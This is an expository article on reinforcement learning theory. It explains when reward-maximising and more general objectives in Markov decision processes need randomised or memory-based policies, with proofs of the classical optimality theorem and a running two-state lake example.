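# Reward maximisation and general objectives in reinforcement learning: when optimal policies need chance or memory

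## What are a reward, a policy and an objective?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning about making sequences of decisions. A learning program, called the agent, chooses an action. The action changes the agent's surroundings, called the environment, and the agent receives a number, called the reward, that measures how good the step was. The aim is to choose actions that maximise the total reward in the long run. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to train programs that play board games, robots that walk and, more recently, large language models.

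Much of this work builds on a classical theorem. If the environment has finitely many states and the agent can always see which one it is in, then some fixed rule that assigns an action to each state earns at least as much expected reward as any other rule, including rules that choose at random or remember the past. (With a deadline, the action may also need to depend on the time.) But many of the things people want from a system are not sums of rewards, so the theorem does not cover them. To find out which of them require randomness or memory, we first need exact definitions of the environment, the rule and the goal.

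### The decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. A starting distribution p₀ gives the probability of each initial state. A reward function r(s, a, s′) assigns a number to every transition. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sets out the model in this form.

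"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat this as a restriction on the state rather than on the process, so the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. A photograph of a chessboard doesn't quite meet this requirement, because it doesn't show whether the king has already moved and so lost the right to castle.

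A Markov reward has the same limitation, since it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Sutton and Barto give typical examples. A robot learning to walk receives a reward at each time step in proportion to its forward motion. A robot escaping from a maze receives −1 for every time step until it is out. A chess program receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

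A small example with two states, Low and High, illustrates these definitions. The states could represent the stock of fish in a lake.

- In Low, "harvest" pays 1 and the state stays Low, while "climb" pays 0 and moves to High.
- In High, "hold" pays 2 and the state stays High, while "harvest" pays 3 and moves to Low.

So the agent can keep fishing a poor stock, let it recover, fish a rich stock with restraint, or empty it for a quick gain. Sutton and Barto's can-collecting robot is a similar example. Its battery is either high or low. Searching for cans earns the most reward but drains the battery, and the robot loses 3 points if it runs flat and has to be rescued. How fast the battery drains is partly random, whereas any randomness in the Low/High example comes from the agent's own choices.

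A trajectory is one full sequence of states and actions, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount. Writing rₜ for the reward at step t, the discounted return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Discounting expresses a preference for early rewards, and it also keeps the infinite sum finite. A reward of 1 at every step for ever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

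The alternative is a deadline, or finite horizon, after T steps:

G = r₀ + r₁ + … + r with index T − 1

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) notes that a sum of this kind is bounded even without discounting, so γ can be 1, although practitioners often keep it lower. If the agent starts in Low and plays climb, hold, hold, harvest, it collects rewards of 0, 2, 2 and 3. With a four-step deadline, the return is 7 without discounting and about 5.6 with γ = 0.9.

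### Policies, chance and memory

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its most general form, it takes the whole history so far, from s₀ and a₀ up to the current state, and gives a probability for each available action. We can simplify a policy by removing the chance or by using less of the history. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) classifies policies by both properties in a grid. This is useful because, depending on the objective, an optimal policy may need chance but not the full history, or the reverse.

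A deterministic policy picks one action with certainty at each choice, while a randomised policy may choose its action at random. The timing of the random choice matters. Suppose the agent starts in Low and tosses a coin once, at the beginning, to decide whether to harvest for ever or to climb and then hold for ever. Half of all trajectories then stay in Low for good. If the agent instead tosses a fresh coin at every step it spends in Low, it eventually leaves with probability 1.

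The two ways of drawing are equally powerful if the agent can see its own actions and has unlimited memory. This is Kuhn's theorem, from game theory. In the lake, an agent using fresh draws can imitate the single toss by drawing only at step 0 and then harvesting whenever it is still in Low. *Different Strokes in Randomised Strategies* (Main and Randour, 2022) shows that the equivalence fails for policies with finite memory, where a single draw at the start can achieve strictly less than a draw at each step.

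Randomised policies also have a practical drawback. In Grand-Clément's medical example, a doctor may find it hard to explain why they chose a treatment partly at random.

The other scale, information, has four main steps on it.

| Kind of policy | What the action depends on | An example in the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | the current state | climb in Low, hold in High |
| Time-dependent | the current state and a clock | climb in Low; in High, hold up to step 9 and harvest from step 10 on |
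| Finite-memory | the current state and a memory with finitely many settings | climb in Low; in High, hold once after each arrival, then harvest |
| History-dependent | everything that has happened so far | climb in Low; in High, harvest only when total earnings so far are a perfect square |

The last example is contrived, but it needs unlimited memory because earnings keep growing and the gaps between squares get wider. Other names for these types of policy appear in the literature. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, list "memoryless" as a synonym for "stationary", and "positional" as a synonym for "stationary and deterministic". "Markov policy" is ambiguous, because some authors use it for a stationary policy and others for a time-dependent one.

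Main and Randour define a finite-memory policy as a machine with a finite set of memory settings, a starting setting and two functions. One function chooses the next action from the current setting and state. The other updates the setting after each step, using the state and the action just taken. Two settings, "just arrived" and "already held", are enough for a policy that holds once and then harvests. In High, the agent holds if the setting is "just arrived" and harvests if it is "already held". The setting switches after either action.

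A clock is also a memory, one whose setting goes up by one at each step, whatever the agent sees or does. With a deadline of T steps, the clock needs only T settings, so every time-dependent policy is a finite-memory policy. Without a deadline, the clock needs infinitely many settings, and neither the time-dependent policies nor the finite-memory policies contain the other class. Mayr and Munday (2022) give an example for MDPs with infinitely many states in *Strategy Complexity of Limsup and Liminf Threshold Objectives in Countable MDPs*. The agent's goal is to maximise the probability that the rewards keep coming back to zero or above, or as near to zero as one likes. A policy may need both a clock and one extra bit of memory to get arbitrarily close to the best achievable probability. A clock alone is not enough in general, and neither is any finite memory alone, even with randomisation.

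Pardo and colleagues give a simpler example of how a clock helps an agent. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and it receives a reward of -1 at every further step there. The best plan is to stay in A until the last step and then jump. If there is more than one step, an agent that cannot tell the time cannot carry out this plan, and the best it can feasibly do is stay in A.

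They solve this by making the remaining time part of the state. The environment then consists of T copies of the original MDP, one for each step, and every action moves the agent to the next copy. The lake with a three-step deadline now has six states, from "Low with three steps left" to "High with one step left", plus an end state. A time-dependent policy on the two original states is a stationary policy on the six. Whether a policy needs memory therefore depends partly on what the modeller puts into the state. Researchers call a state with an added memory variable an augmented state.

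### The four simplest policies

Policies that are both deterministic and stationary are the easiest to write down, because each is a list with one action per state. There are finitely many of them, and their number is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. That gives four policies for the lake and more than a million for a problem with ten states and four actions in each.

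| In Low | In High | Rewards from Low | Rewards from High |
|---|---|---|---|
| harvest | hold | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 2, 2, 2, 2, … |
| harvest | harvest | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 3, 1, 1, 1, … |
| climb | hold | 0, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 2, 2, 2, … |
| climb | harvest | 0, 3, 0, 3, … | 3, 0, 3, 0, … |

To compare them one needs the value function, which gives the expected return from each state under a given policy π:

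Vπ(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], for an agent that starts in s and follows π

Here E is the expected value, the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For the policy that always harvests, with γ = 0.9, the value of Low is 10 and the value of High is 3 + 0.9 × 10 = 12.

A policy is optimal if no other policy, including those that use chance and the full history, achieves a higher expected return. Grand-Clément calls a policy "uniformly optimal" only if it is optimal from every starting point. This is a stronger condition, because a policy can be optimal from Low and still choose bad actions in a state it never reaches. In the lake, which of the four policies is best depends on γ.

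### Three levels of objective

Once the MDP and the policy are fixed, so is the probability of every possible course of events. The probability that a trajectory begins s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ is

p₀(s₀) × π(a₀ | s₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | s₀, a₀, s₁)

and further steps add further factors. A general objective is any rule that ranks policies by the probability distribution over trajectories they produce. This is a very broad definition, but it does leave something out. If two policies differ only in states that the agent never visits, they produce the same distribution, and no general objective can prefer one to the other.

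*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating a goal. Three levels of generality among these are enough to organise the subject.

The narrowest kind of objective is the reward objective, which ranks policies by the expected return of a Markov reward. An everyday example is trying to earn as much money as possible, when each transition earns a set amount and only the total matters.

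More generally, one can score the whole trajectory with a function f and rank policies by the expected score, E[f(trajectory)]. The return is one such score, so these objectives include every reward objective, but f need not be a sum over steps. Suppose a courier must collect a parcel at A and later take it to a customer at B. A trajectory scores 1 if it visits A and later B, and 0 otherwise, so the expected score is the probability of success. Arriving at B counts only if the courier has already visited A, and the step into B does not by itself show whether that happened. Computer scientists often write such goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until".

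Some attitudes to risk can also be expressed as an expected score. Economists commonly model caution with a concave utility function, under which each further unit of earnings adds less utility than the one before. Skalse and Abate explain in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) that one can do the same in reinforcement learning by applying the utility function to the return of each trajectory. The objective is then the expected utility.

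In the most general case, an objective can rank policies by any feature of the distribution over trajectories. The standard example is keeping the variance of earnings low. *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes two investment plans with the same expected return but different variance. An investor may strongly prefer one of them, but both plans, and any random mixture of the two, are equal when ranked by expected return.

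Variance differs from an expected score because a single trajectory has no variance. If one policy always earns 0 and another always earns 10, both have variance zero, but choosing between them with a fair coin toss at the start gives a variance of 25. By contrast, the expected score of such a mixture is always exactly halfway between those of the two policies. In the lake, each of the four policies above has variance zero from a fixed start, so low variance alone would not distinguish them. In practice people want to balance high mean and low variance, a problem that Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011) study in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*.

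Other goals at this level look more like rules than sums. Subramani and colleagues give the example of wanting some outcome to have a probability of at least one half, with no interest in raising it further. They also point out that some rankings do not correspond to any numerical scale. One example may be a lexicographic ranking in which no gain in earnings can make up for even the slightest loss of safety.

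For each level, the question is whether a policy needs chance to be optimal, whether it needs memory, and if so, whether a clock is enough. Mayr and Munday call the answer the strategy complexity of an objective. A proof that stationary deterministic policies suffice must cover every MDP of the relevant kind, but a single MDP in which they all fall short is enough to show that they don't.

More than one kind of policy can be optimal for the same objective, because randomness can sometimes replace memory. Mayr and Munday study infinite MDPs where the goal is to see rewards return to zero or above. They prove that whenever an optimal policy exists, there is a deterministic one that uses a clock and a randomised one that uses no memory.

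## Why can maximum reward be reached without chance or memory?

The classical theorem about reward objectives has two parts, one for discounted returns and one for deadlines. *Lecture 2 Dynamic Programming* (He and Cevher, 2024) states both. The proof uses little more than averages, maxima and a geometric series.

### The theorem

Take an MDP with finitely many states and actions, a Markov reward, and an agent that always sees the current state.

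- **With discounting.** If the agent maximises the expected discounted return, with γ at least 0 and less than 1, then there is a deterministic stationary policy that does at least as well as every other policy, from every starting state.
- **With a deadline.** If the agent maximises the expected sum of rewards over T steps, then there is a deterministic time-dependent policy that does at least as well as every other policy, from every starting state.

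"Every other policy" includes policies that toss coins and consult the whole history. Grand-Clément proves the discounted half in this strong form, and so does Szepesvári (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes*. Both call it the fundamental theorem of MDPs. The lecture notes *MDP Basics* draw the practical conclusion that there is no need to search through complicated policies that use chance and history. In the lake, that leaves four candidates. Their values at γ = 0.9 are:

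| In Low | In High | Value from Low | Value from High |
|---|---|---|---|
| harvest | hold | 10 | 20 |
| harvest | harvest | 10 | 12 |
| climb | hold | 18 | 20 |
| climb | harvest | 14.2 | 15.8 |

The theorem guarantees a policy that is optimal from every starting state, so the agent can choose it without knowing where it will start. This is a stronger result than it may look, because which of two policies is better can depend on the starting state. Compare the first row with the last. Harvesting in Low and holding in High is better if the agent starts in High, but climbing in Low and harvesting in High is better if it starts in Low. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, note that value functions in general give only a partial ordering of policies for this reason. Yet in the lake, climbing in Low and holding in High is at least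 as good as the other three policies in both columns, and every finite MDP has a policy like it. RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem* calls this "somewhat surprising".

The proof also has to show that a best policy exists, which isn't obvious. Once we allow chance and memory, there are infinitely many policies, and their values could get closer and closer to an upper limit that none of them reaches.

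### With a deadline: working backwards

The deadline case is easier because nothing comes after the last step, so an agent with one step left should take the action with the highest expected reward. Once we know what each state is worth with one step left, we can work out the best action with two steps left, and so on back to the start. This method is called backward induction.

Write W(s, k) for the number that the method gives to state s with k steps left:

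W(s, 0) = 0

W(s, k) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + W(s′, k − 1)]

Here Σ is a sum over all possible next states s′. In words, for each action we average the immediate reward plus the worth of the next state, and then we keep the largest of these averages. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech use the same recursion. For the lake, without discounting, it gives:

| Steps left | Low: harvest | Low: climb | High: hold | High: harvest | Worth of Low | Worth of High |
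|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 5 | 7 |

The agent should climb in Low and hold in High until the last step, when it should harvest in either state. After the first row, each extra step adds 2 to both values.

An agent that starts in Low with three steps left should therefore climb, hold and then harvest, for a total of 5. None of the four stationary deterministic policies can do this, because the agent has to hold on its first visit to High and harvest on its second. The best of them climbs in Low and holds in High, for a total of 4.

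We still need to show that W is a limit no policy can exceed, however much it remembers and however it uses chance. The proof goes by induction on the number of steps left. With no steps left, every policy earns 0, which equals W(s, 0). Now suppose the claim holds for k − 1 steps, and consider an arbitrary policy that has reached state s after some history with k steps left. It chooses each action a with some probability, which may depend on the history. If it chooses a, it collects a reward and lands in some state s′ with k − 1 steps left, and from there it can't expect more than W(s′, k − 1). So choosing a is worth at most

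Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + W(s′, k − 1)]

The policy's expected reward is at most a weighted average of these amounts, one for each action. A weighted average is never larger than the largest amount in it, which here is W(s, k), so the claim also holds for k steps.

The agent can reach this limit by taking, for each state and number of steps left, an action that attains the maximum. Every inequality in the argument then becomes an equality, and the agent earns exactly W(s, k). This policy involves no chance and depends only on the current state and the number of steps left, which proves the deadline half of the theorem.

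The method also takes far less computation than comparing every deterministic time-dependent policy. According to the notes from Georgia Tech, its computing time is proportional to T × S² × A, where T is the number of steps, S the number of states and A the number of actions. With ten steps, ten states and four actions, that is about 4,000 elementary operations. There are 4¹⁰⁰ deterministic time-dependent policies for the same problem, a number with 61 digits.

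### With discounting: values that reproduce themselves

Without a deadline, there is no last step to work backwards from, so in the proof we look for a set of values that stays the same when we work backwards by one more step.

**The Bellman operator.** Take any table v that assigns a number to each state, whether or not the numbers are right. Suppose the agent takes one step, receives v(s′) as a final payment for the state where it lands, and stops. The most it can expect from s is

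(Bv)(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γv(s′)]

This rule, called the Bellman optimality operator B after Richard Bellman, turns the table v into a new table Bv. In the lake with γ = 0.9, and with the value of Low listed first, applying B repeatedly turns (0, 0) into (1, 3), then (2.7, 4.7), then (4.23, 6.23). Each application of B is one round of backward induction, so these are the best discounted returns with one, two and three steps left.

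**Contraction.** The operator brings any two tables closer together. Measure the distance between tables u and v by their largest disagreement in any state, and call it d. For a fixed state and action, the immediate reward is the same whichever table we use. Only the final payment differs, by at most d in each next state. Averaging over next states can't increase the disagreement, and discounting multiplies it by γ, so each action's worth changes by at most γd. And if two lists differ by at most γd in every entry, their largest entries also differ by at most γd. Therefore

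distance(Bu, Bv) ≤ γ × distance(u, v)

A map with this property, for a γ less than 1, is called a contraction.

B leaves exactly one table unchanged, and applying B repeatedly to any starting table converges to it. If the first application changes no entry by more than c, the second changes none by more than γc, the third none by more than γ²c, and so on. These changes add up to at most c/(1 − γ), so the entries converge to a limit, which B leaves unchanged. If B left two tables unchanged, the distance between them would also stay the same. But B multiplies the distance between any two tables by at most γ, which is less than 1, so that distance must be zero and the two tables must be identical. This is Banach's fixed point theorem, which Szepesvári proves in full.

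Call the limit v\*. Since Bv\* = v\*, it satisfies

v\*(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γv\*(s′)]

This is the Bellman optimality equation. For the lake at γ = 0.9 it becomes a pair of equations:

v\*(Low) = max(1 + 0.9 v\*(Low), 0.9 v\*(High))

v\*(High) = max(2 + 0.9 v\*(High), 3 + 0.9 v\*(Low))

The values 18 for Low and 20 for High solve the equations. In Low, climbing gives 18 and harvesting gives 17.2. In High, holding gives 20 and harvesting gives 19.2. The fixed point is unique, so no other pair of values solves the equations.

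**No policy exceeds v\*.** So far v\* is only the solution of an equation, and we haven't yet linked it to what an agent can earn. Write q(s, a) for the expression inside the maximum, the worth of taking action a in s if the next state is worth v\*(s′). Now take any rival policy π, with as much chance and memory as we like, and suppose it is in state s at step t after history h. Its expected reward for this step, plus the discounted worth of the next state, is

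Σ π(a | h) × q(s, a) ≤ max over a of q(s, a) = v\*(s)

where the sum runs over actions. Grand-Clément applies this inequality at one step after another. The worth of the next state appears on the left at one step and on the right at the following step, so these terms cancel. After n steps from a starting state s₀, what remains is

expected discounted reward over n steps + γⁿ × expected v\*(state at step n) ≤ v\*(s₀)

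As n grows, γⁿ shrinks to zero while v\* stays bounded, so the second term approaches zero. In the lake, it is below 0.001 after 100 steps. The rival's total expected return is therefore at most v\*(s₀).

**The greedy policy attains v\*.** The greedy policy for v\* takes, in each state, an action with the largest q(s, a), and breaks ties in a fixed way. It is deterministic and stationary, since q depends only on the state and the action. Each inequality in the last argument becomes an equality, so the policy earns exactly v\*(s) from every state s. No policy can do better, which proves the discounted half of the theorem.

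We can use the same argument to calculate how much any other policy loses. The loss from taking action a in state s is v\*(s) − q(s, a), which is zero for the best actions and positive for the rest. The value of a policy is v\* minus the expected discounted sum of its losses. In the lake, the two wrong actions, harvesting in Low and harvesting in High, both happen to lose 0.8. An agent that starts in Low and harvests forever loses 0.8 at every step. Its total loss is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so its value is 18 − 8 = 10, as in the table. An agent that climbs and then harvests makes a mistake only on every second step, so it loses about 3.8, which leaves 14.2.

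The proof also gives a way to compute v\*, which is to start with any table and apply B repeatedly. This algorithm is called value iteration. In the lake, starting from (0, 0), it takes about 50 rounds for both values to come within 0.1 of 18 and 20. But the greedy policy is already correct after one round, when the table is (1, 3) and the policy is "climb, hold". One can't count on this in general. Grand-Clément guarantees that if every entry is within ε of v\*, the greedy policy loses at most 2εγ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and an error of 0.1, this allows a loss of up to 1.8.

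There are other ways to organise the proof. Szepesvári starts with the least upper bound on what any policy can earn from each state. He shows that it satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, using a policy that takes the best first action and then follows a near-optimal policy for whichever state it reaches. RL Theory first compares only stationary policies. It then extends the result to all policies by showing that, for any policy and starting point, some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure, meaning that it spends the same discounted share of time on each state-action pair.

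Computers have checked parts of this theory. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*, formalise the discounted case and the existence of an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. Vajjha (2022), in *On the Reinhardt Conjecture and Formal Foundations of Optimal Control*, describes a similar project in Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs. His result is weaker than the theorem above, because it compares the greedy policy only with other deterministic stationary policies. This restriction makes the proof very short. Let V be the value function of such a policy. Applying B to V can't lower any entry, because B replaces the policy's action with the best one. Repeated applications can't lower any entry either, and the tables approach v\*, so V is at most v\*. This argument doesn't directly cover policies that use their history, because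 their next action isn't a function of the current state.

### Why chance, memory and a clock add nothing

The proofs rely on three separate facts, and each removes one complication from the policy.

**Chance.** Choosing at random between actions gives the average of their values, which can't exceed the largest of them. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason randomisation can't improve on the best deterministic action. In High, at γ = 0.9, holding is worth 20 and harvesting 19.2. An agent that tosses a fair coin on its first visit and then acts optimally can expect 19.6. If it tosses the coin on every visit to High, and climbs whenever it is in Low, its value from High falls to about 17.2. The theorem allows any amount of chance in the environment and rules out only the need for randomness in the agent's own choices.

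**Memory.** In an MDP with a reward objective, a policy gains nothing from using the past, either to take account of what it has earned or to predict what will happen next. The return is a sum, so past rewards add a fixed amount to it whatever the agent does next. Suppose two agents are in High with two steps left and no discounting. One has earned 3 so far and the other 40. If they hold now and harvest at the end, they finish with 8 and 45. If they harvest now, they finish with at most 7 and 44. Holding is better by 1 for both. Roijers and colleagues stress that the Bellman equation explicitly relies on this additivity.

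Under the Markov assumption, knowing how an agent reached High doesn't help it predict what happens next. Statisticians say that the state screens off the past. This is why the inequality for the rival policy had the history h on its left-hand side and only the state s on its right. The history could change the weights in the average, but not the values being averaged.

This also helps explain how one policy can be best from every starting state. The best way to continue from High is the same whether the agent started there or climbed there from Low. The agent can therefore choose each state's action separately, and a good choice in one state never forces a worse choice in another.

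**A clock.** With a constant discount factor and no deadline, the problem that remains always looks the same. From step t onwards, the agent's rewards contribute

γᵗ × (rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …)

to the return. The expression in brackets is what an agent starting afresh in the current state would maximise. The factor γᵗ makes everything smaller by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which action is best. An agent in High at step 500 faces exactly the choice it faced in High at step 5.

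With a deadline, only this last fact stops being true. The arguments about chance and memory still apply, so the agent needs only a clock. In the lake without discounting, High is worth 2 more than Low while at least one step remains, and the two are worth the same once time is up. Climbing gives up a reward of 1 to reach High, so it is better at every step except the last. Harvesting in High is worthwhile only at the last step, because it earns 1 extra but leaves High.

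The same comparison shows how the best policy depends on γ. Under "climb, hold", High is worth 2 more than Low for any γ. The agent gets this advantage one step later, so it is worth 2γ now, compared with an immediate reward of 1. Climbing and holding is therefore best when γ is above 0.5, and harvesting everywhere is best below 0.5.

### The theorem does not say that every optimal policy is simple

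The theorem guarantees that at least one optimal policy is deterministic and either stationary or, if there is a deadline, time-dependent. There may be others, and they may be arbitrarily complicated, so Grand-Clément warns against speaking of "the" optimal policy. *Fixed Points of the Set-Based Bellman Operator* (2020) likewise notes that an optimal policy need not be deterministic or stationary, but that the one derived from the Bellman operator is deterministic.

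The lake at γ = 0.5 is an extreme example. The best values are now 2 in Low and 4 in High. In Low, harvesting gives 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and climbing gives 0.5 × 4 = 2. In High, holding gives 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 and harvesting gives 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. Both actions in each state achieve the best value, so every policy is optimal. This includes a policy that chooses by tossing a coin at each step, and one that harvests in High only when the total reward so far is a perfect square.

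RL Theory points out that such ties can be extremely common. If we add a copy of an existing action, with the same rewards and transitions, the two tie wherever the original was best, whatever those rewards and transitions are. The agent can then choose between them by chance, or based on something that happened long ago, without lowering its expected reward.

According to Grand-Clément, a stationary policy is optimal from every starting state if and only if, in each state, it gives positive probability only to actions that attain the maximum in the Bellman optimality equation. If each state has only one such action, the optimal stationary policy is unique and deterministic. If some state has several, any mixture of them is also optimal. All optimal policies share the same value function v\*, as Roijers and colleagues note.

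We have still more freedom if we care about only one starting state, because the policy can then prescribe anything in states it never reaches. But choosing at random between two such optimal policies at each step can give a policy that isn't optimal, as an example from Grand-Clément shows. From the start, action 1 leads to room X and action 2 leads to room Y. In X, action 1 leads to a good place that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and action 2 leads to a bad place that gives no reward. In Y, the two actions are swapped. Always taking action 1 leads to the good place, and so does always taking action 2, so both policies are optimal from the start. But an agent that tosses a coin at each step to choose between the actions ends up in the bad place half the time.

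Tossing a coin in each room to choose between the policies can fail because each policy picks the wrong action in the room it never visits, and the coin can combine the first step of one with the second step of the other. If the agent instead tosses the coin once at the start and follows the chosen policy throughout, it always reaches the good place. Choosing between the policies anew in each state is also safe if both are optimal from every state, because every action either might take is then a best one.

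When policies tie, the reward objective does not favour the simple ones. In the lake at γ = 0.5, an agent that harvests at every step has the same expected return as one that chooses every action by coin toss, so an algorithm that maximises this return could produce either.

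## What does the guarantee depend on?

Besides a Markov reward, the proof of the classical theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a constant discount factor or a known deadline, a state that the agent can see in full, and transition probabilities that the agent knows and that do not react to its policy. If one of these assumptions fails but the agent still cares only about expected reward, the guarantee sometimes still holds. In other cases, the agent needs a clock, memory or chance, or there is no best policy.

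### Long-run average reward

Discounting gives early rewards more weight, which makes little sense for, say, a power station that will run for decades. An alternative is to maximise the average reward per step in the long run:

g = limit, as T grows, of E[sum of the first T rewards] / T

In the lake, an agent that starts in Low averages 2 per step if it climbs and holds, 1.5 if it alternates between climbing and harvesting, and 1 if it always harvests. Rewards from any finite number of steps don't affect the average, so an agent that spends a million steps in Low before it climbs and holds still averages 2.

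*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) explains why this objective is hard to work with. The Bellman operator is no longer a contraction and may have several fixed points, so the earlier proof fails. The average can also jump when the policy barely changes. If the agent climbs out of Low with probability 0.001 at each step and then holds, it averages 2, because it will eventually climb, but it averages only 1 if that probability drops to zero.

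Even so, every finite MDP has a deterministic stationary policy that maximises the average reward. The proof uses Blackwell optimality, a stronger property that David Blackwell introduced in 1962. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it maximises the discounted return for every γ close enough to 1.

To see that such a policy exists, fix a deterministic stationary policy and treat its value as a function of γ. The value solves a set of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two polynomials. Starting from Low, the lake gives:

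| In Low | In High | Value from Low | Average reward from Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| harvest | either action | 1/(1 − γ) | 1 |
| climb | hold | 2γ/(1 − γ) | 2 |
| climb | harvest | 3γ/(1 − γ²) | 1.5 |

Two ratios of this kind are either equal everywhere or equal at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many policies and states, the ranking of policies changes at only finitely many values of γ, the largest of which is below 1. A policy that is optimal for one γ above that value is therefore optimal for every higher γ too. In the lake, the ranking last changes at γ = 0.5, so "climb, hold" is Blackwell-optimal.

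Multiplying a discounted value by 1 − γ puts it on a per-step scale, and as γ approaches 1 the result approaches the policy's average reward. For "climb, hold" it is 2γ, which approaches 2. Since a Blackwell-optimal policy has the highest value for every γ near 1, it also has the highest average. Policies with memory can't do better, even though their averages may never settle. When an average doesn't settle, the lowest level it keeps returning to is used instead.

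Grand-Clément and Petrik add that every finite MDP has a threshold, the Blackwell discount factor, above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. One can therefore maximise the average reward by solving an ordinary discounted problem with γ above this threshold, which depends on the problem. If holding in the lake gave a reward of 1.01 instead of 2, climbing and holding would beat staying in Low only for γ above about 0.99.

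Average reward is one way to model an agent that will run for a long but unknown time. A stricter requirement is that a single policy do best for every sufficiently distant deadline, and here the guarantee fails. Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*, study an agent that tries to reach a target state before time runs out. In one of their examples, the agent can use a method that succeeds with probability 1/2 at every step, or it can repeat a three-step cycle in which only the middle step can succeed, with probability 7/8. The steady method is ahead after one step, the cycle is ahead after two, and they are level at 7/8 after three. This pattern repeats every three steps, so neither is better for all long deadlines. They also construct an MDP in which, for every policy, some other policy is more likely to have reached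 the target at all deadlines from some point on.

### Infinitely many states or actions

Suppose a bottle of wine is worth 1 − 1/n if its owner opens it in year n, and the owner doesn't discount. Opening it in year 2 gives 0.5, and opening it in year 100 gives 0.99. The owner can always get more by waiting another year, but gets nothing if they never open it. Every policy earns less than 1, although some come as close to 1 as we like, so no policy is optimal. The state is the bottle's age, which has infinitely many possible values.

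Discounting removes this problem if rewards are bounded and each state has finitely many actions, because the contraction argument still works and each state has a best action. With infinitely many actions, discounting isn't enough. For example, if an agent has one state and infinitely many buttons, and button n gives a reward of 1 − 1/n, then no button is best, whatever the value of γ.

Without a bound on the rewards, even the argument against chance can fail. Suppose an agent can press only one of infinitely many buttons, and button n (n = 1, 2, 3, ...) gives a reward of 2ⁿ. Any deterministic choice yields a finite reward. But if the agent picks button n with probability 1/2ⁿ, each button contributes 1 to the expected reward, so the total is infinite. A weighted average of finitely many numbers can't exceed the largest of them, but here there is no largest reward. *Determinacy in Stochastic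 Games with Unbounded Payoff Functions* (Brázdil, Kučera and Novotný, 2012) uses a similar example to show that an optimal policy may require randomisation. Brázdil and colleagues also note that in infinite games against an opponent, optimal policies can need infinite memory, even if the player only wants to reach a target.

### Other ways of discounting

In the lake, to be in High rather than Low at the next step, the agent gives up 1 reward now and gets 2 more at that step. Being in High at a given step therefore increases the return exactly when that step's weight in the return is more than half the previous step's weight. With a constant discount factor γ, each step's weight is γ times the previous step's.

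Now suppose the lake has two owners, one with a discount factor of 0.8 and the other with 0.1, and the agent maximises the average of their two returns. The weights of successive steps are 1, 0.45, 0.325, 0.257 and so on. The weight falls by more than half only between the first two steps. Starting from Low, the best plan is therefore to harvest at step 0, climb at step 1 and hold from then on, which is worth 4.21. The best deterministic stationary policy, which climbs at once and then holds, is worth 4.11. An agent can recover part of the difference by acting randomly instead of keeping track of the step. If it harvests in Low with probability 0.2 at each step, and otherwise climbs, it earns about 4.12.

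Hyperbolic discounting, which economists and psychologists use to describe human impatience, has a similar effect. It gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. For k = 2 the weights are 1, 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on, and again only the first drop is more than half. These weights add up to infinity, so the problem needs a deadline. If the deadline is far off, the best plan again begins by harvesting once and then climbing.

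In both cases, as with a deadline, the agent must keep track of time but needs no other memory and no randomness. The only missing condition is a constant ratio between successive weights.

All this assumes that the agent chooses a plan at step 0 and sticks to it. Suppose instead that it reconsiders at every step and measures delay from the present. In the lake with two owners, it decides at step 0 to harvest now and climb next. At step 1 the weights start again at 1 and 0.45, so it makes the same decision again, and it never climbs. By the standard it used at step 0, its return is only 3.06, less than if it had climbed immediately.

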